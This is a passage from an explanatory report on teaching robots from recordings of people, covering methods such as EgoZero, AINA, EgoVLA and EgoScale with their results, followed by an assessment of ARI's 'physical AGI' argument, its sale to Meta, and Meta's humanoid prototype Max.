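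Here hₜ is HaMeR's set of points at time t, Ĥₜ is the palm's position and rotation according to HaMeR, and Hₜ is the palm's position and rotation according to the glasses. Tₜ is the camera's position and rotation, and T₀ is its starting position and rotation. (The paper puts the inverse on Hₜ instead of Ĥₜ, which works if both describe the camera relative to the palm.) Suppose HaMeR estimates that the palm is 50 centimetres ahead of the camera and the thumb tip is at 58. If the glasses measure the palm at 44 centimetres, the thumb tip must be at 52. If the wearer has leaned forward by 10 centimetres, the tip is 62 centimetres ahead of the camera's starting point.

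Third, the computer has to locate the oven. As in Point Policy, a person marks points on one image and software finds them in the others. The glasses have no depth sensor, so the computer uses the natural movement of the wearer's head. When a camera with focal length f (in pixels) moves sideways by a distance B, a point at depth Z shifts in the image by

d = fB / Z.

If the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and moves 20 centimetres, an oven handle 1 metre away shifts by 120 pixels in the image. The tracking software tends to lag behind the camera. If it measures a shift of only 114 pixels, the handle seems to be 105 centimetres away. The computer therefore looks for the handle position that best fits all the images, with a small penalty for greater distance to counteract the lag. This works only if the oven stays still until the person touches it.

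Fourth, behaviour cloning trains a policy that takes the oven's points and the fingers' recent positions and predicts where the thumb and index finger will be next and whether they will be closed. During training, the computer shifts each recording by up to 50 centimetres in each direction and rotates it by up to 30 degrees, so the policy has to learn where the hand should be relative to the oven.

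Finally, an iPhone replaces the glasses at the robot's table. Its depth sensor locates the oven's points, and a calibration with a printed marker relates the phone's coordinates to the robot's. The policy might predict fingertip positions on either side of the handle, and the arm's controller calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there. The gripper closes when the policy's gripper output crosses zero, and the arm follows the next predicted points to pull the handle down. The policy keeps using the oven's initial points, so it gets no direct sign if the handle slips out of the gripper.

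The team tested a Franka arm 15 times on each of seven tasks, at a table where nobody had recorded any demonstrations. One comparison method learned from images. Another predicted only where to grasp and release, and moved in a straight line between those points.

| Task | EgoZero | Straight line between two points | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an oven | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Put bread on a plate | 11 | 0 | 0 |
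| Sweep a board | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Erase a whiteboard | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort fruit | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| All, out of 105 | 74 | 34 | 0 |

EgoZero's overall success rate of 70 per cent is impressive for a robot that had contributed no data. But moving in a straight line worked about as well on the oven and towel tasks, so they are weak evidence for the learned movement. Sweeping and erasing are better evidence because the arm has to follow a curved path. Every trial failed when the team left out the random shifts and rotations. Every trial also failed when the team estimated depth from single images, using a model whose errors exceeded 5 centimetres.

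Liu and colleagues estimate that the recorded finger positions are off by 1 to 2 centimetres. That error is small enough for an oven handle but too large for a key or a USB plug.

### Smart glasses and a five-fingered hand

Pinto's group returned to the glasses in November 2025, while he was running ARI. *Dexterity from Smart Lenses* (Guzey, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes AINA, which controls a five-fingered hand. Pinto is the only one of the paper's 13 authors without a Meta affiliation. The paper doesn't mention ARI, which Meta bought about six months later.

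The second generation of Aria glasses has a wide enough stereo view to estimate depth directly, so AINA can track objects while they move. For each task, people spent about ten minutes recording 50 demonstrations wherever they liked, and recorded one more at the robot's table. The computer lines up the 50 recordings with the one from the table. It shifts each recording so that the object's centre is in the same place, and rotates it about the vertical axis until the hands start in similar positions. If someone worked at a counter 15 centimetres higher than the robot's table, the shift lowers the whole recording by 15 centimetres.

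The single recording made a large difference, as a comparison on two tasks shows.

| Human recordings used | Press a toaster | Pick up a toy |
|---|---|---|
| One at the robot's table | 30% | 10% |
| Fifty made elsewhere | 0% | 0% |
| Fifty, with the one used only to line them up | 0% | 10% |
| Fifty, with the one used only for training | 60% | 20% |
| Fifty, with the one used for both | 86% | 86% |

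The method in the second row resembles EgoZero but lacked the printed marker that EgoZero used for calibration, so it doesn't test EgoZero itself. The result still suggests that recordings from other places are of little use until something connects them to the robot's surroundings. When the team raised the table, a person had to record another demonstration at each new height. Across three heights, the robot then picked up the toy in 13 of 30 trials and wiped the surface in 18 of 30.

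AINA worked with new objects that had similar shapes, such as another toaster, but performed poorly when the shape or weight was very different. It also has no information about force. When the predicted thumb comes within 5 centimetres of another finger, the software moves the fingers closer together to imitate a squeeze, which would not be adequate for fragile objects such as a raw egg.

Other groups have continued to use both points and glasses. *HumanEgo* (2026) also uses Aria glasses but edits the video to replace the person's arm with a virtual gripper. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) extends Haldar and Pinto's method to hands with several fingers and adds videos from the internet.

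### One policy for people and humanoids

Wang's group treated a person as another humanoid. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded 26,824 human demonstrations with virtual reality headsets and 1,552 demonstrations with teleoperated robots for *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, a project led by Xuxin Cheng. At 30 frames a second, that is about 28 hours of human data and 6 hours of robot data.

The policy describes people and robots with the same 54 numbers. Six give the rotation of the head, 18 give the position and rotation of the two wrists, and 30 give the positions of the ten fingertips. Retargeting and inverse kinematics then turn the predicted numbers into joint angles for an H1 robot, which moved its arms, hands and neck while its legs stayed still.

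People did the tasks about four times as fast as a teleoperated robot, so the team slowed the human recordings fourfold. In the hardest part of one grasping test, the robot succeeded four times in ten with this adjustment and one in ten without it. It never succeeded when the policy received joint angles for the robot and hand positions for people, probably because the policy could then distinguish robot data from human data and learned them as separate skills. The team also asked people to sit upright and keep their bodies still, because the robot couldn't lean or twist as they could.

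The next table compares the combined policy with one trained only on robot data. "New" means the background, object or position was missing from the robot data, though the human recordings included some of these conditions.

| Task | Familiar, robot data only | Familiar, with human data | New, robot data only | New, with human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a cup between hands | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 36 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
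| Grasp from the side | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Grasp from above | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Pour a drink | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All | 42 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 59 of 170 | 101 of 170 |

Human data helped most in conditions the robot data didn't cover, which is what a company hoping to work in unfamiliar homes would want. The paper describes the gain in new conditions as nearly 100 per cent, but successes rose from 59 to 101, a gain of 71 per cent. Some of that gain may come from the shared 54 numbers rather than the human data, because the policy trained only on robot data received joint angles instead.

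The cup-passing task is a cleaner test because two of its tablecloths appeared in neither kind of recording. On those, the robot succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with human data and 22 of 40 without it. The policy had therefore learned something from the human recordings that applied beyond the tablecloths in them.

Recording people was also much faster than teleoperating a robot. A grasping demonstration took 4.1 seconds with a headset, including the time to reset the scene, and 19.7 seconds by teleoperation. For pouring, the figures were 4.9 and 37.3 seconds.

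### EgoVLA: people first, then the robot

EgoVLA, which appeared in July 2025 while ARI was in business, applied the idea to a vision-language-action model. The paper lists UC San Diego as Wang's only affiliation and includes co-authors at Nvidia. Yang and colleagues combined four existing collections of first-person video that included hand positions. The videos showed people using tools, assembling furniture and handling household objects. Together, the collections yielded about 500,000 pairs of images and actions, or roughly 46 hours at three images a second.

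The model predicts the next second of movement for both hands from the previous second of video and a written instruction. For each hand, it outputs the position and rotation of the wrist and 15 numbers that describe the shape of the hand. After training on the human video, its predictions of wrist position were off by about 8 centimetres on average. The predicted path changed when the instruction changed from putting something in a drawer to taking it out, so the model had learned some connection between words and movement.

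On a robot, inverse kinematics turns the predicted wrist position into arm angles, and a small network turns the predicted fingertip positions into commands for the finger motors. The model can therefore, in principle, control a robot after learning only from people, but it failed every task until the team trained it further on robot data.

That data consisted of 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of 12 tasks, all with a simulated H1. Seven tasks were short, such as opening a laptop, and five had several stages, such as sorting cans. The team tested each policy 27 times per task with familiar backgrounds and 66 times with new ones. The table gives average success rates.

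| Training data | Short tasks, familiar | Short tasks, new | Long tasks, familiar | Long tasks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human video only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All robot data, no human video | 65% | 51% | 27% | 11% |
| Human video and half the robot data | 48% | – | 7% | – |
| Human video and all the robot data | 78% | 69% | 46% | 29% |
| All robot data, separate ACT policy per task | 25% | 25% | 2% | 1% |

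Comparing the second and fourth rows shows that human video helped, and that it helped more with new backgrounds. The model in the third row had 46 hours of human video but only half the robot demonstrations, 50 fewer per task. It did worse than the model that had all the demonstrations and no human video.

EgoVLA has no published results on a physical robot. Its designers used simulation so that others could repeat the tests, and said the tests weren't meant for direct transfer to a real humanoid.

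### Larger tests at other laboratories

The founders worked with tens of hours of human video, which is too little to test a claim about scaling. Two companies with more data and computing power have since run larger experiments, and they tested different things.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence asked whether a robot could learn something that appeared only in human recordings. They started with π0.5, a model already trained on a large and varied collection of robot data. For each of four tasks, people wearing a head camera recorded three to five hours of demonstrations of something absent from the robot data. The team then continued training the model on an equal mix of these demonstrations and robot data from the most similar task.

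| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Score without human data | Score with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The home used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Pack eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

In the egg task, the robot could already put eggs into cartons, but without regard to colour. After training on the human recordings, it sorted about four more eggs correctly per trial.

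The gains depended on π0.5's earlier training. The human recordings helped less, or not at all, when the team started with models trained on less varied robot data. Without any such training, the model's internal codes for human and robot images were completely separate, and they began to overlap as the robot data became more varied. A company would therefore have to collect a lot of robot data before it could use human data in this way. The human recordings also had no gripper data, because the team found it too hard to estimate how far a person's hand was open. The model had to learn when to grip from robot data alone.

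Nvidia tried the opposite order, starting with recordings of people and adding robots later. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, more than 20 times as much as earlier projects used. The recordings came from 9,869 places, including homes, factories and shops.

They found that the error in predicting people's hand movements fell steadily with the amount of video,

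error ≈ a − b·log(hours),

so each doubling of the data reduced the error by about the same amount. This pattern fitted almost perfectly between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. More importantly, models with lower errors also did better on a physical robot with two 22-jointed hands. The robot did five difficult tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. Its average score for completing them rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

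That is a gain of about 0.095 per doubling. If the trend continued, the score would reach its maximum of 1 after three more doublings, at around 170,000 hours, but it would probably level off first. Two open questions in the survey are how far the trend extends and how much of the benefit depends on the robot's hand being so similar to a person's. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence on the second question. The same training also raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks they tried with a Unitree G1, whose hands have three fingers.

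Each of these tasks still had its own robot demonstrations, 20 for rolling up a shirt and 100 for each of the others. The best version of the model also trained on a smaller collection in which people and robots did similar tasks at matching tables. This collection contained about 50 hours of human data, recorded with gloves and with cameras placed like the robot's, and 4 hours of robot data. After this step, the robot could fold shirts with up to 88 per cent success from one new demonstration, although the smaller collection already included folding. Zheng and colleagues concluded that human recordings make robot data more effective but don't replace it.

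The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments differed. Physical Intelligence added a few hours of human data late in training and tested the robot on things that no robot had demonstrated, so the model already had to be able to connect people with robots. Nvidia used thousands of hours of human data early in training and then demonstrated each test task on the robot. Nobody has yet reported how a robot trained on as much human data as Nvidia used handles a task that appears only in the human recordings.

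*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (November 2026) reports a newer experiment that supports the trend. The experiment varied the human recordings used in training from 0 to 7,831 hours and kept the robot data, simulated data and number of training steps the same. On four physical tasks with 20 trials each, success rose with every increase in human data. Because only the human data changed, this is good evidence that the human recordings caused the improvement. The experiment doesn't show how little robot data would have been enough.

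### The robot data that was still needed

These projects used such different amounts of data that they can't be ranked fairly, but they can be clearly grouped by whether the system needed a robot during training.

| System | Recordings of people | Robot data | Robot in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Policy | 190 demonstrations | None | Arm with gripper |
| EgoZero | 700 demonstrations | None | Arm with gripper |
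| AINA | 51 demonstrations per task | None | Arm with five-fingered hand |
| Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy | 26,824 demonstrations | 1,552 demonstrations | H1 |
| EgoVLA | About 46 hours | 1,200 demonstrations | Simulated H1 |
| π0.5 with human video | 14 hours | Large general collection, plus data from similar tasks | Physical Intelligence's robots |
| EgoScale | About 20,900 hours | 4 hours, plus 20 to 100 demonstrations per task | Wheeled humanoid |

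The three systems without robot data, all from Pinto's group, learned each task separately, and a person had to specify which points or objects mattered. They show that a robot can learn a simple task entirely from recordings of people, but not whether one general model could learn thousands of tasks that way. The models that came closest to being general all used robot data. A company of ARI's size could easily have collected Nvidia's 4 hours of robot data, but would have struggled to match Physical Intelligence's general collection.

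Recordings of people may be least useful for teaching a humanoid skills that cameras show poorly, such as balance. A person reaching for a low shelf shifts weight between their feet, but a video from their glasses shows almost nothing of how they do it. A humanoid would still have to learn this with its own body, most likely in simulation, as AMO did. None of the founders' robots in these experiments walked, and Nvidia locked its robot's base and torso in place.

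## What did ARI mean by "physical AGI", and does its argument hold?

When Wang announced ARI's sale to Meta in May 2026, he wrote that the company had set out to "achieve physical AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Waters quotes Wang describing the physical version as "a truly general-purpose physical agent".

Wang didn't say which tasks this agent should be able to do, how often it should succeed, or what test would show that a company had built one. Physical AGI might include a robot that did most of the housework in most homes, or only one that could learn any manual job, from plumbing to surgery.

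### Other uses of the words

The Decoder explained physical AGI as AGI for the real world, which leaves the same questions open. "Physical AI" is a much broader term, which Waters uses for models that act through robots instead of only producing text, images or code. A robot that only sorts parcels can therefore use physical AI, and a company can sell physical AI for years without coming close to physical AGI.

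Wang's idea is easy to confuse with another one about robots and AGI. In its summary of TechCrunch's report on the sale, the news site daily.dev mentions a belief in the industry that AI has to train in the physical world to reach AGI. On that view, robots are a way to make AI more intelligent, whereas for Wang the physical work was the goal.

Wang's post ended by saying that the team would help bring "personal superintelligence into the physical world". "Personal superintelligence" is Meta's term, and Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* describes an AI for each person that helps them achieve their own goals. Superintelligence normally means ability well beyond a person's, but a robot that cleaned as well as an ordinary cleaner would be very useful.

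### A version that could be tested

A measurable definition would have to answer several questions. The answers below are only examples.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which jobs? | 100 manual jobs that outsiders pick at random from a long public list |
| Where? | Homes and workplaces that supplied no training data |
| How much preparation? | A spoken instruction and at most one demonstration |
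| How reliable? | At least 99 per cent success at each job |
| How fast? | At most twice as long as a competent person takes |
| How much help? | No remote operator |
| How safe? | No more injuries or breakages than a person causes |

The share of jobs that meet the standards for reliability and speed is

G = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[pᵢ ≥ 0.99 and tᵢ ≤ 2hᵢ],

where N is the number of jobs, pᵢ is the robot's success rate at job i, tᵢ is its average time and hᵢ is a person's. The bracket counts as 1 if the robot meets both standards and 0 if it doesn't. A company could define physical AGI as a G of at least 0.9. That threshold is arbitrary, but outsiders could check it.

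Testers would need about 300 successes in a row at each job to be fairly confident that a robot's true success rate was above 99 per cent, because a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Many of the founders' experiments had 5 to 20 trials per task. Even after 20 successes out of 20, testers could be equally confident only that the true rate was above about 86 per cent.

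A success rate of 99 per cent may still be too low. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes at that rate. It would need a rate of 99.99 per cent to make only one. In early 2026, Epoch AI's evaluation found no robot ready for commercial use at any of six household tasks, so none was near physical AGI by this standard.

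### Four claims

Wang's post makes an argument for joining Meta, which consists of four claims:

1. Customers' needs are so varied that a company should train one general agent instead of building a specialised machine for each job.
2. The agent should be a humanoid.
3. The training data should come largely from people's own experience, because teleoperation alone can't supply enough.
4. Meta has the other components that the plan requires.

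The only evidence Wang offered was ARI's undisclosed work with customers, which supports the first claim. The post also announced a sale, which gave Wang a reason to present Meta as the right place for the work.

### One general agent or many machines?

The best argument for a general agent is that most manual jobs are too small to automate one at a time. Suppose that designing a specialised system costs S per job, that developing a general agent costs G once, and that adapting the agent to each job costs a. For n jobs, the general agent is cheaper to develop when

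G + na < nS, or n > G / (S − a).

If S is $500,000, G is $100 million and a is $50,000, the general agent becomes cheaper at about 220 jobs. If adaptation costs $400,000 instead, that rises to 1,000 jobs. The argument therefore depends on how much a robot's experience of old jobs helps it with new ones. Newt's results in simulation were encouraging, since practice at 200 tasks made it much faster at learning others. With 20 people, ARI could hardly have built a new system for every customer, so it's easy to see how its business led Wang to this view.

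But specialised machines are often cheaper and more reliable. According to Rachman and colleagues, about 5 million industrial robots are in use, and most deployed robots repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars. Humanoids are far less common. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000 shipments in 2026, which may be too high, since the trade index HumanoidMegaHub reports just over 38,000 in the first nine months, with most of the recent growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues.

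Companies could also build a few dozen types of robot, each good at a family of similar jobs. One general model could even control several of these types, since a general agent doesn't need a single body. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, quotes the chief executive of Figure, a humanoid company, who left out this option when contrasting millions of types of robot with "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks".

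A supporter of general robots could reply that they don't have to replace specialised machines. A dishwasher cleans plates better than any humanoid is likely to, but somebody still has to load it. General robots make the most sense for short, varied jobs like this, where no single one justifies its own machine. The case for them is weak in a factory that repeats one movement all day. ARI's "high-value labor markets" could include both kinds of work.

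### Does the agent need a human body?

People built kitchens, stairs and tools for their own bodies, so a robot of the same shape should be able to use them without alterations. A humanoid may also learn more easily from people. In an announcement quoted by Brooks, Figure argues that a humanoid can learn from everyday video because its viewpoint and movements mirror a person's. *Human-as-Humanoid* (2026) pursues the same idea with robot bodies that closely match a person's.

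These two arguments justify different parts of a human-like body. Learning from video is a reason to give a robot human-like hands, arms and camera positions, but it doesn't require legs. EgoScale's main test robot had a wheeled base, and EgoZero's arm had only a two-fingered gripper. Legs help on stairs and rough ground, but many hospitals, warehouses and shops have level floors and lifts, so wheels would often be enough there. Pinto's own group put its research robot on wheels.

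Legs also make a robot more dangerous. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking humanoid because a falling one can hit them hard. He warns that small humanoids give a false sense of safety. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass rises eightfold, and Brooks says that the energy involved rises at least as much. For a simple fall, the increase is larger still, because the centre of mass also starts twice as high:

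E = mgh, so E rises by 2³ × 2 = 16.

A 48-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.75 metres above the floor would release up to 350 joules if it fell, about as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 3.6 metres. A robot with a low, heavy wheeled base usually stays upright even if its power fails.

A commenter on Brooks's article, apparently speaking for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that the company had a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely work beside people in industry. Until then, barriers would separate its robots from workers. The plan could solve the problem for factories by late 2027, but such barriers aren't practical in a home.

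According to Brooks, two-fingered grippers date from the mid-1960s and remain the most common robot hands because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. He expects manufacturers to put wheels, grippers and extra sensors on their robots and keep calling them humanoids. HumanoidMegaHub already describes a wheeled Swiss factory robot called AIR as a humanoid, and reports that it has passed reliability benchmarks of 98 per cent in real factories. If Wang's "humanoid" includes such machines, his claim is easier to defend but much less useful as a guide to what to build.

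ARI had a better case for human-like arms and hands than for legs. The case for legs is strongest in homes with stairs, where falls would also be hardest to guard against.

### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks published his article in September 2025, while ARI was in business. He had founded Rethink Robotics, which made the Baxter robot that Pinto used for his first grasping experiments. He criticized Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on video of people at work, but he didn't mention ARI. His argument has four steps.

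1. Neural networks have done very well at recognising speech, labelling images and producing text. In each case, engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what people need to understand it. Speech software, for example, usually divides sound into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of work on telephone networks.
2. Human dexterity depends on touch. Brooks cites a laboratory video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she takes about four times as long and repeatedly fails to pick up a match. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip.
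3. Engineers have no established way to record touch, store it and play it back, as they can with sound and images.
4. Video of people's hands therefore leaves out information that a robot needs, and more video will leave out the same information.

Brooks also doubts that a policy is the right thing to learn, because he thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

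The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned to handle matches before she lost the feeling in her fingertips. One reader objected that a system that had never had touch might learn to rely on other signals. Brooks answered that he did not object to other kinds of sensor and was arguing only that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough.

Another reader pointed out that sceptics had said much the same about language. They had expected a computer to need experience of real cups before it could use the word "cup" well, and large language models proved them wrong. Brooks admits that the models' success surprised him. But a language model trains on text and produces text, so its data contains examples of the kind of output it has to produce. A robot has to produce forces as well as movements, and video shows forces only indirectly, for instance when a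 sponge bends.

Robots have since done more with cameras than Brooks's argument might suggest, both in Holson's household challenges and in the EgoScale tests. But the models in both cases also trained on robot data, so the results don't show that video of people is enough by itself.

ARI's founders partly agreed with Brooks. In the talk that the Bloustein School reported, Pinto had also called for touch and planning. Wang's phrase "human experience" could include touch as well as video. But people would have to put on a glove like the one in *Feel the Force* every time they recorded touch, which removes much of the advantage of learning from everyday life.

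A robot could instead learn where to move by watching video and how hard to press by practicing. Pinto's group tried something similar on a few tasks in *Touch begins where vision ends*, but nobody has shown that it works for thousands of tasks.

Brooks (2026) predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. Rachman and colleagues quote him as expecting robots in daily life within five to ten years, and as saying that three years earlier his answer would have been probably not in his lifetime. Both men have a commercial interest, since Google DeepMind develops models for robots and Brooks's current company sells wheeled robots to warehouses.

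### What could Meta add?

Wang wrote that Meta's "ecosystem" had the key components but didn't list them. The obvious candidates are computing power and smart glasses.

Meta has the computing power. It planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Waters. IBM's *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* describes two planned groups of data centres, Prometheus and Hyperion, that would each use gigawatts of electricity. A start-up could not have matched this. But computing power helps only if there is enough training data, and robots have far less than language models do. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens.

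Smart glasses might close that gap. The estimate below compares a thousand paid workers who each record six hours a day with a million glasses owners who each share one hour a day. EgoVLA used three images per second of video, or 10,800 an hour. At that rate, 10 trillion images would take about 926 million hours of video.

| Amount of video | 1,000 paid workers | 1 million glasses owners |
|---|---|---|
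| EgoScale's 20,854 hours | 3.5 days | 30 minutes |
| 1 million hours | 5.5 months | 1 day |
| 926 million hours | About 420 years | 2.5 years |

The last row is only a rough guide, because an image isn't equivalent to a token and much everyday video would be repetitive or useless. But it shows that Meta's glasses would matter if robots need as much data as language models, since only a company with very many willing customers could collect that much this way. If a million hours of video is enough, companies can buy it.

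Other companies are already buying such recordings. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work. It says its customers include three leading AI laboratories. Tesla has its own workers wear cameras on helmets and backpacks. Researchers are also sharing data. The references in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) list Wang as a co-author of EgoVerse, a 2026 collection of first-person recordings from around the world.

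Paid workers can also record what a robot needs, such as 50 ways to load a dishwasher, while glasses owners mostly film what they want to remember. Consumer glasses would also have to track the wearer's head and hands, as Meta's research glasses do, or other software would have to estimate where the head and hands are.

Meta has tested glasses that record much more of the day. The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a prototype that could take a photo every few seconds and sample sound continuously. Some analysts saw this as a way to collect data for robots. Photos taken seconds apart would miss most hand movements, though a robot could still learn from them where people keep their cups. Meta said it wouldn't store the raw footage, although information taken from it could still be used in training.

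Privacy may limit what Meta can collect. In September 2026, Bell's *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* reported that owners could opt out of letting Meta train AI on what their glasses recorded. Bell's *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (2026) explained that the same setting affects whether Meta's workers can review photos and videos. The people an owner films don't get this choice. CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* describes a woman who discovered she had been secretly filmed and said she'd had no say in it. Videos of housework would often show children, guests and medicines. There is no public evidence that Meta trains robots on recordings from its customers' glasses.

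Meta therefore offered ARI money, computing power and possibly data on a scale few rivals could match. Wang's post doesn't show that the data was available for robots, or that nobody else could supply enough.

### The founders' work at Meta

ARI's team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs and was to work with Meta Robotics Studio. Wang gives his title on X as research director at the lab. Pinto wrote on his home page that he leads work on advanced robotics models there, according to Doolpa's *Meta Acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to Build the 'Android of Humanoid Robots'* (2026). Meta planned to use ARI's technology with its own robot hardware and software, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Acquires ARI to Fuel Humanoid Robot Push*, which cites Bloomberg.

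Meta also plans to license its hardware, sensors and software to other robot makers. The Decoder compares this to Android, the operating system that Google supplies to phone manufacturers. The comparison has limits, because an app can run on thousands of phone models, but a policy trained for one robot may make another fall over. Wang's group usually trained its balance controllers for particular robots.

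NaVILA suggests one way around this problem, since one language model steered different robots through separate leg policies. Meta could similarly supply the model that interprets instructions and let each manufacturer supply the controller. But a business that sold software for many different robot bodies would depend less on Wang's claim that the agent should be humanoid.

### Max

In October 2026, The Information reported that Meta had built a humanoid prototype, internally named Max, with the Chinese robotics company Fourier. The fullest public summary of the report is BigGo ファイナンス's *メタ、中国のフーリエと3カ月で「Max」ヒューマノイドロボットを開発 Museの「身体」として* (2026), in Japanese. Max is about 1.5 metres tall, weighs about 48 kilograms and runs on Nvidia's Jetson Thor chip. It has speakers, a display that imitates facial expressions, and five-fingered hands for picking up small objects.

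The companies built it in about three months, and Meta showed it to some employees in late August. Li-Chen Miller, Meta's vice-president for robotics products, spent about two months at Fourier's factory in Shanghai. In September, the companies began work on Max 2, which is planned to have a redesigned torso, better hands, a projector and extra sensors for stairs.

Meta wants the robot to become a physical form of Muse, its AI model and assistant. BigGo ファイナンス attributes this description to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, while TMTPost's *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”* attributes it to Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Meta's long-term aim is a household robot for consumers. It uses the current prototypes only for research and has set no launch date, according to TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026).

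Most of these details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (AsiaOne, *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says*, 2026). Meta did describe the purpose of its work with Fourier, so the partnership is not in doubt.

Max partly fits Wang's argument. It's a humanoid with five-fingered hands, and Meta, its maker, also sells camera glasses. The sensors planned for Max 2 suggest that Meta wants it to climb stairs. But the summaries by BigGo ファイナンス, TMTPost and TechNode don't mention touch sensors, any chores Max has completed, or training on video of people.

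None of these accounts connects ARI's people or methods to Max. BigGo ファイナンス mentions the purchase of ARI only as background to Meta's robotics work. TMTPost says that Max has its own software platform for controlling movement but doesn't say who wrote it. ARI's team could have contributed, since work on Max apparently began in late May, a few weeks after the sale, and Wang and Cheng had tested software on Fourier's GR-1 humanoid in 2024. Neither fact is strong evidence that they did, because Fourier could have supplied the controller itself and Meta had other robotics staff.
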